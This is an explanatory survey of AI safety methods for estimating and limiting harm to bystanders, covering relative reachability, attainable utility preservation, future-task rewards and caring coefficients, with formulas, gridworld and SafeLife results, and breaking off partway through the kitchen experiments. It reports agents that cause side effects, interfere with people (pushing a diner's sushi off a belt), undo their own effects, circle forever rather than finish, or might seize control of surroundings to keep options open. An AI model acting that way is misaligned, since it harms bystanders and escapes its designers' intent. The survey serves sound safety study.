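# Estimating harm to bystanders whose goals and utilities an AI agent cannot observe

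## What does it mean to harm a bystander whose goals are unknown?

An AI agent is a program or robot that chooses its own actions to complete a task. It usually works for one user in a place shared with other people, called bystanders. The agent's actions affect these bystanders, who did not set its task and have not told it their goals. AI safety researchers have proposed several ways for an agent to estimate and limit the harm it does to bystanders. They have tested most of these methods only in gridworlds, small simulated floor plans on which an agent moves one square at a time, so nearly all the numerical results come from very simple environments.

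*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical robot cooking in a kitchen that university students share. The robot takes ingredients out of the fridge, makes its meal and stops. It is rewarded for the meal and penalized for every extra step, so it leaves the fridge door open. The rest of the food spoils and the next student cannot cook, but the robot still scores well because its designer supplied no other measure.

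Software can do much the same. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for everyone else on the team to arrange their own work. This can happen without malice, because the assistant's objective does not account for the team's lost flexibility.

### States, rewards and values

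Most researchers in this area describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (complete descriptions of the world at one moment), a set of actions, and the probabilities of moving between states when the agent takes a given action. The agent also receives a number, called a reward, after each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state.

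The value function gives the total future reward that an agent can expect from a state if it follows a certain policy:

V(s) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Attainable value is this discounted total for an agent that pursues a given goal as well as it can.

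A bystander has a value function too, and with it one can write down what harm means. Suppose a student loses one point for every step and needs ten steps to make a salad in the kitchen as the robot found it. Ignoring discounting, that kitchen is worth −10 to the student. If the robot leaves the bowls in a cupboard three steps further away, the kitchen is worth −13, and the robot has cost the student three points. In general:

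harm = V(baseline) − V(what the agent leaves behind)

where V is the bystander's value function. The subtraction is easy. The trouble is that the robot can learn its own value function by practising its own task, and has no such access to the student's.

One must also choose a baseline, the state or course of events with which to compare the agent's effects. The simplest is the starting state. But Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, pointed out that penalizing every departure from the starting state would lead an agent to resist changes that other people make, a fault known as interference. They suggested comparing instead with what would have happened if the agent had stayed passive. The robot would then not be penalized for the milk turning sour overnight if that was going to happen anyway. But passivity is sometimes hard to define. For example, it is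 hard to call a robot passive if it suddenly stops moving while carrying a heavy box.

Once designers have an estimate of harm, they usually add it to the agent's task reward as an auxiliary reward, to discourage side effects or harm to others. Alamdari and colleagues give the task and the other people's prospects separate weights, which they call caring coefficients. If the weight on other people is zero, the robot leaves the fridge open, as before.

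### Side effects and externalities

A side effect is a change to the environment that the agent's task did not require. In the standard example, from Amodei and colleagues, a robot moving a box across a room knocks over a vase because the vase stands on the shortest path. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also has walls, electrical sockets and furniture, and nobody can list everything in advance. If the objective covers only the box, breaking these other things carries no penalty, so the robot would break them for even a tiny gain in speed.

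The same paper treats avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, and adds: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." An externality is, roughly, an uncompensated cost to third parties, though *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that economists have no single agreed definition. A broken vase is a side effect whether or not anyone minds, but it is an externality in this sense only if it harms someone else.

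Side effects are an imperfect proxy for harm. A robot that wipes down a dirty counter on its way out causes a side effect that probably nobody minds. It is easier to overlook that the task itself can cause harm. In a later version of the kitchen example, from *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024), the robot should not finish the milk if others may need some. But if the recipe calls for all of it, using up the milk is part of the task, not a side effect. A method that penalises only changes outside the task would therefore miss the harm to the next student, who is left with no milk.

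Purchases by AI agents have the same structure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how an agent's order for supplies affects the vendor's books, a rival's revenue and, if the product matters for safety, the risk to workers. None of these parties helped decide to let the agent place orders. Few people would want an agent to avoid every such effect, since almost any purchase takes a sale from some competitor. Estimating harm therefore requires deciding which losses count as well as detecting that someone is worse off, and the mathematics of value functions does not settle which losses count.

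An agent may also perceive an effect without knowing that it is unwelcome. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, describe a robot that detects the scratch it made on a wall but has no information that the scratch is undesirable. Their other example is a self-driving car that drives through puddles at full speed and splashes pedestrians, which is optimal if the car's objective is to minimize travel time. One remedy they review is user feedback, but this is a weak remedy for bystanders because the user is inside the car and doesn't get splashed.

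### Why methods for cooperating agents do not carry over

There is an older body of work on measuring what one agent does to everyone else. In cooperative multi-agent learning, many agents share a team reward, a single score that the designer observes and that all of them are meant to raise. An agent in a large team cannot easily tell whether its own action moved the score or somebody else's did. The difference reward solves this by subtraction:

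D_i = G(z) − G(z without i)

G is the team score, z is what all the agents did (or the state they produced), and the second term is the score the team would have had without agent i's contribution. An action that raises D_i also raises G, and most of the noise from the other agents cancels out.

*Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rădulescu, Vrancx and Nowé, 2017) studies a problem in which one hundred agents choose among six sections of a beach, each with a capacity of six. A section with x visitors adds x·e^(−x/6) to the team score, G. The sixth visitor to a section raises G by about 0.03, and the seventh lowers it by about 0.03, so the seventh receives a negative difference reward and learns to go elsewhere. The highest possible score is 11.04, which the agents reach by putting six visitors on each of five sections and the remaining seventy on the last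 one, which then adds almost nothing. A team score can be at its maximum while most of the agents are in an overcrowded section, because it doesn't protect anything the designer leaves out of it.

The guarantee that comes with such rewards could help a bystander, but it covers only a function that the designer has written down. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) calls this function "world utility", and calls a system "factored" when the side effects of an agent's private gain cannot lower it. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) states that computing the second term requires the complete reward function or a simulator that can be reset and rerun. The paper also presents a version for unknown reward functions, in which a neural network learns to predict the reward. The network trains on the shared reward that the agents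 receive at each step, so someone still has to supply that reward.

Recent work on teams of language models has the same starting point and often uses the Shapley value, which averages an agent's marginal contribution over all the groups it could join. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) approximates this value from the accuracy of the team's answer, and *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) from a success score for the whole system.

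In the kitchen there is no G, so only the baseline half of the difference reward, "the world without agent i", still applies. With a good simulator, the robot could work out what the kitchen would have looked like had it never cooked, but it could not score the two kitchens from the student's side. The robot and the student are also not cooperating. Alamdari and colleagues say they deliberately avoided a multi-agent set-up because an agent in the real world cannot compel people to cooperate, or to do so rationally and consistently.

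*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) comes closer to the bystander problem. In its warehouse example, a robot working alone causes no harm, but several robots carrying large shelves through a narrow corridor together block it for human workers. The robots first plan their own tasks without considering this blockage. A central monitor then computes a penalty for their joint behaviour, and a second component divides it into individual penalties. For each robot, this component looks for the lowest penalty the team could have had if that robot had changed only the features it controls, such as the size of its shelf. The robots plan again, giving their tasks priority over reducing the penalties.

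Suppose two robots incur the maximum joint penalty of 10. The first could have reduced it to 4 by itself, and the second could have changed nothing. The paper's formula then assigns about 6.2 to the first and 3.8 to the second. The robot that could have done more to help gets more of the blame, but the one that could do nothing still gets some.

In a test with two small physical robots, side effects occurred in about 40% of the states they encountered without any mitigation, 39% with an adapted difference reward and 10% with a version of the blame method. An adaptation of the reward from *Be Considerate* did worse than no mitigation, at 47%, but it used shares of the joint penalty in place of bystanders' value functions, so it is a poor test of the original idea. Two robots on one map are weak evidence in any case. More importantly, the monitor can only divide blame if it starts with a function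 that gives the penalty for every joint state, either from its designers or from human feedback. The system therefore has information about the workers' inconvenience, even though the robots do not.

### What the agent may not know

A bystander's value function depends on their reward, the actions available to them and the policy they follow, and it assumes that a bystander exists. An agent can be uncertain about any one of these while knowing the others.

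Yang and colleagues observe that an assistant often doesn't know bystanders' objectives, which vary widely. One colleague may badly need a meeting room that another has no use for.

Harm also depends on what the bystander is able to do, so a robot that knows the bystander's goal can still misjudge the harm. A tall robot that has a student's exact recipe may put the salt back on the top shelf, where the student, who is shorter, has trouble reaching it. A kitchen that is clean enough for most people is unusable for someone with a severe allergy.

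The harm also depends on how bystanders respond. A student who finds the oven occupied, for example, might wait, cook something else or switch the robot off. Alamdari and colleagues assume that other people follow fixed policies and start only after the robot has finished. Yang and colleagues also use a fixed policy for the bystander in their experiments, but the bystander moves about while the assistant works. They acknowledge that real people may adapt when an assistant keeps getting in their way.

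Finally, the agent may have no sign that the bystanders exist. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to an outside service and slows it down for other users. Nothing in the agent's task refers to those users. Alamdari and colleagues give the agent a list of possible value functions with a probability for each, so it does not need to know how many bystanders there are. The entries may stand for several people, or for several guesses about one person. However, someone has to write the list, and it will leave out any bystander the writer did not think of.

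An observer can't easily tell these gaps apart. A student who never touches the oven may dislike baking, be unable to work the controls, or be waiting for the robot to move. If the robot breaks the oven, the student who was waiting can't make dinner, but the one who dislikes baking loses nothing.

### Five families of method

Some methods have the agent preserve its own future options. Relative reachability, as *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) summarises it, penalises actions that reduce the agent's ability to reach desirable states, and attainable utility preservation penalises actions that substantially change how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. Other methods include estimates of bystanders' value functions in the agent's reward, so that the agent counts what bystanders can still achieve after it has finished. Where many utilities are possible,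 a designer can combine them into one measure of harm, for instance by averaging them or taking the worst case. Methods that protect bystanders' power to act don't consider their goals. They measure how many choices people still have, or their empowerment, which uses mutual information to measure how much people's actions determine their future states. The remaining methods try to infer what bystanders want from evidence such as their behaviour.

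## Does protecting its own future options make an agent protect others?

The robot in the shared kitchen can calculate what it would lose by an action, but not what the next student would. If it breaks the only mixing bowl, it can no longer make anything that needs one, and a student who hoped to bake probably can't either. Several early methods for limiting side effects depend on this overlap. They measure how much an action changes what the agent could do afterwards and adjust its reward accordingly.

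*Towards a New Impact Measure*, the essay that introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP), explicitly uses the agent's own attainable utilities as a proxy for the goals that humanity can attain, because defining impact by humanity's goals directly would be complicated. Whether bystanders benefit depends on how good the proxy is.

### Measuring lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

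task reward − β · d(s; s′)

Here s is the state the agent has brought about, s′ is the baseline state, d measures the deviation between them, and β sets how much the deviation matters. The weight lets the agent take irreversible actions that the task needs. An agent making an omelette must break eggs, and the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. The time saved by knocking over a vase should be too small to outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

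The simplest choice of d depends on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = expected value of γ^N

where N is the number of steps from x to y by the best route. With γ = 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and a state the agent can never reach again has a reachability of 0. The trouble with using 1 − R(s; s′) as the penalty is that it hits its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. Once the agent has broken the eggs, it can break a hundred vases at no extra cost.

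Relative reachability avoids this by averaging over all the states the agent might want to reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

|S| is the number of states. If some state x was two steps away in the baseline and is now five steps away, its reachability has fallen from 0.81 to 0.59, and it adds 0.22 to the sum. States that have become easier to reach add nothing. Each further broken vase removes all the states in which that vase was whole, so the penalty keeps growing.

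AUP replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. In the version that Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, use, the agent's reward for taking action a in state s is

R(s, a) − (λ/n) · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here n is the number of auxiliary reward functions, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the value the agent can attain for the i-th one if it takes action a in state s and then pursues that reward as well as it can. ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and λ has the same role as β. If there is one auxiliary reward per state, which gives 1 for reaching that state, AUP is close to relative reachability. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) reported that AUP matched or outperformed relative reachability on benchmark tasks.

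The AUP formula takes an absolute value, so it penalises gains as well as losses. If the agent picks up a master key, AUP adds a penalty, but relative reachability doesn't because the agent has only gained options. AUP's penalty could protect bystanders from an agent that gathers power over them. But AUP also penalises the robot for repairing a broken oven, even though the students would presumably welcome the repair.

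### The future-task reward

These formulas seem sensible, but Krakovna later described her own as somewhat ad hoc. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start instead from the reason side effects matter, which is that people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. If nobody were ever going to use the room again, a broken vase would make no difference. The agent therefore receives an auxiliary reward for being able to carry out future tasks that it does not yet know:

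r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability of future task i, and Vᵢ(s) is the expected value of γ^N, where N is now the number of steps the agent would need to complete task i from state s. Each future task i is to get the world into a state gᵢ, and the paper makes all the tasks equally likely.

At each step of its real task, the agent draws a future task at random and simulates the best policy for it from the current state. The simulation returns γ^N if it reaches the goal after N steps and 0 if it runs out of time. The agent averages the results of several draws, then multiplies the average by β and by D, which is 1 if the real task has just ended and 1 − γ otherwise (1 − γ can be read as the chance that the task ends at this step). It adds the result to the ordinary task reward and takes its next real action. It never performs the future tasks. The designer sets β as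 high as possible while still letting the agent finish its current task.

A reward for reversibility is the special case with a single future task, "put everything back as it was".

### How the agent comes to take someone's lunch

Krakovna and colleagues had already built an environment in which rewarding an agent for keeping its options open can lead it to interfere with someone else. In a sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt moves one square each time the agent acts, carrying a dish of sushi towards a hungry diner, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent's only task is to reach a goal square. But once the diner has eaten the sushi, any future task that involves it is impossible, so the reward gives the agent a reason to push the dish off the belt.

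This is interference. By the 2020 paper's definition, an auxiliary reward creates an incentive to interfere if, on that reward alone, some policy scores higher than the baseline policy (the default course of action, such as doing nothing).

A world with two states is enough to show how easily this happens. Call them x₀, in which the food is still there, and x₁, in which someone has eaten it. The baseline policy lets the world move from x₀ to x₁, and there is no way back. The agent can also choose an action that keeps the world in x₀. In x₁ the agent can complete task 1 at once (V₁ = 1) and can never complete task 0 (V₀ = 0). In x₀ it can complete task 0 at once and task 1 after one step, so V₀ = 1 and V₁ = γ. Both policies start in x₀ and collect the same reward there. From then on, their discounted totals are:

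baseline policy: γβ · F(1)

staying in x₀: γβ · (F(0) + γF(1))

Staying is better whenever F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1). With γ = 0.99, the agent has an incentive to hold on to the food unless task 1 is at least a hundred times as likely as task 0. The agent loses almost nothing by waiting, because it can still let the food go one step later, whereas letting the food go now makes task 0 permanently impossible.

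People often do irreversible things, such as eating, spending money and throwing out old furniture, and an agent with this reward would have some reason to stop them. In a note added to a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna warned that such an agent might try to gain control of its surroundings to keep them stable and prevent people from eliminating options. An agent with no auxiliary reward would have left the sushi alone, so in that case the safety measure causes the harm.

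### Filtering out what would have happened anyway

The remedy is to reward the agent only for future tasks that would still have been possible by default. The designer supplies a baseline policy, and the agent works out the state s′ that this policy would have produced by now, starting from the beginning. In each simulated future task, a reference agent sets out from s′ while the real agent's simulation sets out from s. The reward arrives only when both have reached the goal, so whichever gets there first has to wait. The value of the task becomes

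Vᵢ(s, s′) = expected value of γ^max(N, N′)

where N and N′ are the numbers of steps the two agents need. In a deterministic world, in which each action has exactly one possible result, this equals min(Vᵢ(s), Vᵢ(s′)).

In the restaurant, the reference agent did nothing and the diner ate the sushi. The reference agent's value for any task that needs the sushi is therefore 0, so the minimum is 0 whatever the real agent does, and the real agent gains nothing by pushing the dish off the belt. For a vase that would have stayed whole by default, the reference value might be 0.9. If the real agent breaks that vase, the minimum drops from 0.9 to 0.

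The general proof is that the minimum of V(s) and V(s′) cannot exceed V(s′), which is what the agent gets by following the baseline policy. So when the agent has no task, following the baseline is at least as good as anything else. The incentives are the same as those of relative reachability, because max(0, V(s′) − V(s)) equals V(s′) − min(V(s), V(s′)), and the agent cannot change V(s′).

This calculation gives no value to the diner or the meal. The agent leaves the sushi alone because the diner eating it is part of the default course of events. Suppose the state records only whether the dish still exists, and the agent bins it just before the diner would have picked it up. The auxiliary reward falls for that one moment. Afterwards, the dish would be gone with or without the agent's interference, so the penalty disappears even though the diner is still hungry. If the state also recorded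 whether the diner had eaten, the penalty would reflect this harm, but someone would have to know to include that information.

The proof also fails when events are partly random. Krakovna and colleagues describe a room in which a person walks in and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere with the person in those cases, and should not break the vase itself in the other 90%. To do both, it must compare its effects with what would have happened on that particular occasion, rather than with an average over all occasions. In a simulator, this can be done by rerunning the world with the same random numbers, but the paper offers no way to do it outside a simulator.

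### When should the comparison begin?

The future-task method runs its baseline policy from the start of the episode, which Krakovna and colleagues call the initial mode. AUP and the later version of relative reachability use a stepwise mode, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step only.

The stepwise mode has difficulty with delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, its breaking is already the default outcome. Designers therefore add inaction rollouts, which simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing from that point on. These catch the falling vase but miss some other cases. In the paper's main example, an agent must open the front door to leave for the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

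With the stepwise mode and rollouts, the agent receives a penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door. Once it is outside, doing nothing leaves the door open and the vase breaks. The baseline now includes a broken vase, so the agent has no incentive to close the door. In the initial mode, the baseline is still a world in which the agent never left the house and the vase is whole, so the agent has an incentive to close the door. Much the same problem arises for the student whose food spoils because the robot left the fridge open. The robot had to open the fridge, and it has a reason to close it only if the baseline is the world before the fridge was opened.

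The initial mode has its own fault, called offsetting. For example, an agent might be rewarded for taking a vase off the conveyor belt, where it would otherwise fall off the end and break. Because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, the agent can reduce the deviation by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward. Krakovna and colleagues therefore preferred the stepwise mode in their 2018 paper. By 2020 they had changed their recommendation, arguing that undoing one's own effects is sometimes right, as with the door, and that a better task reward, given for every state in which the vase is whole, would prevent bad offsetting.

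It is not clear that task rewards can do that. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised the case of an AI system that finds a cure for cancer. The people it cures live longer and do things they would not otherwise have done, and no designer could list those good effects in advance. Krakovna agreed that this was difficult and called the choice of baseline an open problem. An agent that works for years would be comparing its effects with a world in which it had been idle for years, and that comparison becomes less relevant over time. Resetting the comparison after each completed sub-task might help, but she thought this was ad hoc too.

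Gridworlds have an action for doing nothing. In other environments, someone has to decide what counts as passive, and the 2020 paper assumes that the designer has already done so.

### Results in gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested their method in small grids where the agent can move in four directions or stay put. One grid is the sushi restaurant, another has a vase on the shortest path, and a third has a box in the way. The agent can push the box into a corner, where nobody can retrieve it, or take a slightly longer route and push it somewhere it can be retrieved. In Soko-coin, the agent collects coins among two or three boxes and can save time by jamming the boxes against walls.

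The agents learned by trial and error. Some calculated the future-task values exactly, and others used a small neural network that estimates the value of any goal from any starting point. The table shows how many times per episode, on average, each agent interfered with the sushi or caused a side effect during the last 1,000 training episodes.

| Auxiliary reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
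|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, no baseline, neural | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, baseline, neural | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact agent with a baseline did everything right in four environments and ran out of memory in the fifth. The baseline affected only interference, not side effects. The reversibility agent failed wherever the task itself required something irreversible. Collecting a coin, for example, makes the starting state unreachable, so jamming the boxes could not lower the agent's reversibility reward any further. Its clean score in the restaurant is an accident of the design, because the starting state there is unreachable whatever the agent does. The reversibility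 reward is therefore always 0 and gives the agent no reason to touch the sushi.

The neural version was noticeably less reliable, and it matters more for larger problems, where exact calculation is impossible. With three boxes, it still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no auxiliary reward. The experiments count objects that the agent moved or broke, but none of them measures whether a second person could do less as a result.

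### AUP in a larger world

Turner and colleagues later tested AUP in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a large grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. SafeLife has billions of possible states, while the earlier gridworlds had dozens. The agent earns reward for building grey patterns in marked places or for removing red cells. The task reward ignores fragile green patterns, which represent things the agent should leave alone. The side-effect score measures how much the green cells at the end differ from how they would have evolved without the agent.

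The agent used a single auxiliary reward, and nobody chose what it represented. While the agent first moved at random, a neural network learned to compress its observations into one number. That number became the auxiliary reward, and the agent had to preserve its ability to earn that reward. The baseline was an agent trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, on the task reward alone.

In the easiest building task, AUP caused 27.8% of the side effects that PPO caused. In a task with randomly appearing yellow cells, it caused 39% while earning 111% of PPO's reward. But when the agent had to remove red cells, AUP prevented only about a quarter of the side effects, and in a building task with more green cells it caused 63% of PPO's side effects and earned less reward than PPO. A much cruder penalty, which counts the cells that differ from their starting values, protected the green cells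 better in both of those tasks, though it reduced reward. When yellow cells appeared at random, however, it usually earned no reward at all, roughly as one would expect from a penalty that compares a world that changes by itself with its starting state.

It is surprising that one arbitrary reward works at all. Turner and colleagues suspect that attainable values are strongly correlated, so that destroying a pattern makes many goals harder to achieve at once, and measuring any one of them would reveal the damage. This is also the best reason to hope that the method could help bystanders, because a person's goal might be among those made harder. SafeLife cannot test that, because nobody in the game needs the green cells for anything, and Turner and colleagues say that they neither assume nor model the presence of another agent. They also tested the agents on the same levels used for training.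 The weight λ must be chosen carefully, because the agent stopped moving altogether when the researchers raised it far enough.

### From Q-values to overseers' ratings

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* carries the AUP penalty over to language models. It keeps the arithmetic and changes what goes into it:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

a₀ is a cautious default action, and each qᵢ can be any numerical score, such as a rating from another model. The weight on the penalty is no longer fixed. It rises after a violation and falls after a safe step, so that the long-run rate of violations approaches a target chosen by the designer.

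The paper tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games full of moral choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the available actions for their likely reward in the game, and five instances of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated them for harm prevention, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. In one game, a target of 10% reduced the violation rate from 21.5% to 10.9%, and the average reward fell from 54 to 49. In a second game, the same target reduced violations from 30% to 8.2% and kept 76% of the reward.

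These five ratings judge how the agent treats people, not what it could still achieve itself, so the result is no evidence that preserving one's own options protects anyone else. The experiment also relied on knowing a good deal about harm beforehand, because the default action in each scene was the one with the fewest violations. Sonnet 4.5 supplied both the counts used to choose that default and the violations that make up the final rate.

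The paper also compares its adjustable weight with fixed-weight AUP in a 10-by-12 grid where the numbers of eight species change with the seasons. Harm is the number of animals in the cells the agent enters. Over 70 steps in summer, the fixed-weight version did more harm than the adjustable one (88 against 61) and spent longer standing still. In winter the adjustable version did more harm (55 against 19) because it explored 36 cells, while the fixed-weight version explored 19. The two versions had nearly equal violation rates, about 22.5% and 22.9%, and the adjustable one earned a total reward of 70 against 62. The paper describes the extra winter harm as a correct trade-off. However, a target rate does not protect any particular animal, and even here the auxiliary rewards specified each species the agent was supposed to spare.

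### From the agent's options to someone else's

Suppose, generously, that a bystander has exactly the agent's abilities and that their goal is one of the states in the relative-reachability sum. The penalty then includes their loss, but divides it by the number of states:

bystander's loss ≤ |S| · penalty

In a world with 10,000 states, a penalty of only 0.0001 can mean that one person's goal is completely lost. The penalty is usually larger, because a goal like "the vase is whole" covers many states that are all lost together. But a goal that depends on a rare arrangement gets very little weight, however much the person cares about it.

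The assumption of equal abilities often fails, as with the tall robot and the allergic student. Access can differ too. If the robot locks the pantry and keeps the key, it can still reach nearly every state it could before, a step or two later, but the students can no longer reach any state that involves food.

AUP can also underestimate harm that happens before an action is reversed. Turner and colleagues show that it penalises easily reversible actions only lightly. A delivery robot parked across a doorway can drive off at any moment, so its penalty is small, but the person waiting behind it can't move it and may miss a train.

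One defence of the method accepts all this. According to Turner and colleagues, there is often a "true" reward function that the designers failed to write down, and in a factory it would include not injuring the workers. If the agent preserves its ability to do well by that function, the designers can correct its instructions later and little is lost. This aim is reasonable, but the method protects what the agent could do for people once someone redirects it, and that someone is normally the user or the designer. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) draws the same distinction, describing the futures that AUP and the future-task method protect as "the agent's own options". Its own method first limits harm to the recipient, and lets the agent pursue its objective only within that limit.

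### The bucket of water

All these methods began with the hope that an agent could avoid doing damage without knowing what people value. Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, argued that this is impossible. In his example, a robot has to cross a shallow pool, and the fastest route involves kicking a bucket of water into it. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the water in the pool. If people care only about having a bucketful of water, the robot can refill the bucket and the action is reversible. If someone has balanced the salts for an industrial process, reversing the action takes a lot of work. If the water came from the last bath that someone's husband took before he died, the action is irreversible.

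Alex Turner replied that the robot could walk round the bucket. He added that AUP is meant to stop agents from taking power away from people, and literal reversibility hardly matters for that. Armstrong answered that almost every action is irreversible by the standards of some utility function, so a robot that avoided all such actions would do nothing. He concluded that the robot must sometimes kick the bucket, and that only human preferences determine when it should.

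Another commenter, michaelcohen, replied more promisingly that if the salt mixture is expensive to recreate, losing it sets back every goal the water would have been useful for. AUP would then measure a larger loss than for ordinary water, without any information about preferences. That seems right for the industrial bucket, but it does not help with the bathwater, which is useless for almost any other purpose and matters because of where it came from.

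Krakovna accepted the core of Armstrong's objection in the same discussion, and in the AXRP interview she said it was "probably not possible" to build an impact measure that is both value-agnostic and useful. She credited the point to Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, but did not think it ruled out impact measures. A designer could put human preferences into the description of the state, which should be as coarse as possible while still recording the differences people care about, or could give more weight to the future tasks that matter most to people. In the bathwater example, someone would still have to tell the robot about the husband. A separate penalty of this kind might also be easier to inspect than a single learned reward, though she was less sure that it would be easier than learning what people value in general.

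## What changes when the agent counts what bystanders can still achieve?

One remedy for the problem of the tall robot and the shorter student is to calculate other people's future options rather than the agent's. In *Be Considerate*, Alamdari and colleagues add to the agent's reward the future value that other people can expect once the agent has finished. The agent can then account for an allergy or a short reach, but someone has to supply the other people's value functions, which the methods in the previous section did not need.

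### The reward

The agent acts in the first stage until it reaches a terminal state, where its task is over and it can receive no more reward. Other people then follow their fixed policies in the second stage. In real kitchens and offices, agents and people rarely take turns like this, though Alamdari and colleagues suggest in a 2021 preprint of the paper that a household robot working while the residents are out is fairly close to this setup.

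When the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′, its reward is

α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′), if the task continues

α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′), if s′ is terminal

Here r₁ is the agent's own task reward, and α₁ and α₂ are the caring coefficients. V is one possible value function for whoever acts next, P(V) is its probability, and the sum runs over a finite list of such functions. If α₁ = 0, the agent ignores r₁.

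Suppose the robot thinks the next student is equally likely to want a salad or a cup of tea. If it leaves the bowls in the far cupboard, the salad-maker loses three points and the tea-drinker loses nothing, so the expected loss is 1.5. With both coefficients at 1, the robot will take one extra step, but not two, to put the bowls somewhere better.

Each V in the list can represent a different person, a different guess about one person, the combined prospects of a whole group, or an average over the places where the next person might start. The formula treats all these cases alike, so one student with a 10% chance of losing 30 points counts the same as ten students, each equally likely to come next, one of whom is certain to lose 30. The sum also rewards the agent for making people better off than they were at the start. Alamdari and colleagues propose one variant that removes this reward and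 another that uses the worst case instead of the average.

### The future-task reward as a special case

The future-task reward adds a fraction (1 − γ) of its auxiliary term at every step and the full term at the end. If there is no discounting, γ is 1, so the additions before the end vanish. Set α₁ = 1 and α₂ = β, and let P(V) be the total probability of the future tasks that have value function V. The two formulas are then identical:

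r₁(s, a, s′) + β · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ(s′), if s′ is terminal

Each Vᵢ is the agent's own value under its best policy, while in *Be Considerate*, V can belong to someone else who has different abilities and follows a mediocre policy.

Krakovna and colleagues defined the value of a task as γ^N, where N is the number of steps the task would take. Without discounting (γ = 1), this value is 1 for any N, so their reward depends on whether a task is still possible but not on how long it would take. The value functions in the kitchen experiments below do depend on the number of steps.

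### An agent that never finishes

The reward includes other people's prospects only when the agent finishes, so the agent may do better by never finishing. Suppose it loses one point per step, γ is 0.99, both coefficients are 1, and finishing would leave the next person with a value of −200. The agent loses 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 points if it walks in circles forever and 199 if it finishes on its next step, so it will walk in circles and the next person will never get to use the kitchen.

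Alamdari and colleagues prove that every optimal policy finishes the task if there is no discounting, every step has a negative task reward, and some policy is certain to finish from any state. Under these conditions, a policy with any chance of going on forever has an infinite expected loss, while a policy that is certain to finish has a finite one. Their experiments use no discounting and subtract a point per step, but many jobs do not meet these conditions. For example, a robot that earns a reward for every minute it keeps a room warm has no negative task reward that would give it a reason to finish.

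### Four kitchen scenarios

The kitchen experiments compare three robots. The first has only its task reward. The second also counts how well the next task could go, but calculates this from its own abilities, as in the future-task method (without that method's baseline). The third uses the next student's actual value function instead. Both caring coefficients are 1, and every action carries a one-point penalty.

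The table gives the extra steps for the robot and then for the next student, compared with what each would have needed from the starting state without considering anyone else. An ∞ means the student cannot complete the task, and a negative number means the student saves steps.

| Robot's reward | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, 0 |
| Task and next task, with the robot's abilities | 1, 0 | 1, ∞ | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
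| Task and next student's value | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In the salad scenario, the robot has to close the fridge and the student has the same abilities as the robot, so the two more careful robots do equally well.

In the peanut scenario, cooking contaminates the kitchen. Cleaning takes one step and is enough for most people, but a student with an allergy needs the kitchen disinfected, which takes two. The robot that imagines doing the next task itself only cleans the kitchen, because it has no allergy and would gain nothing from a further step. The student still can't cook. The robot with the student's value function takes both steps.

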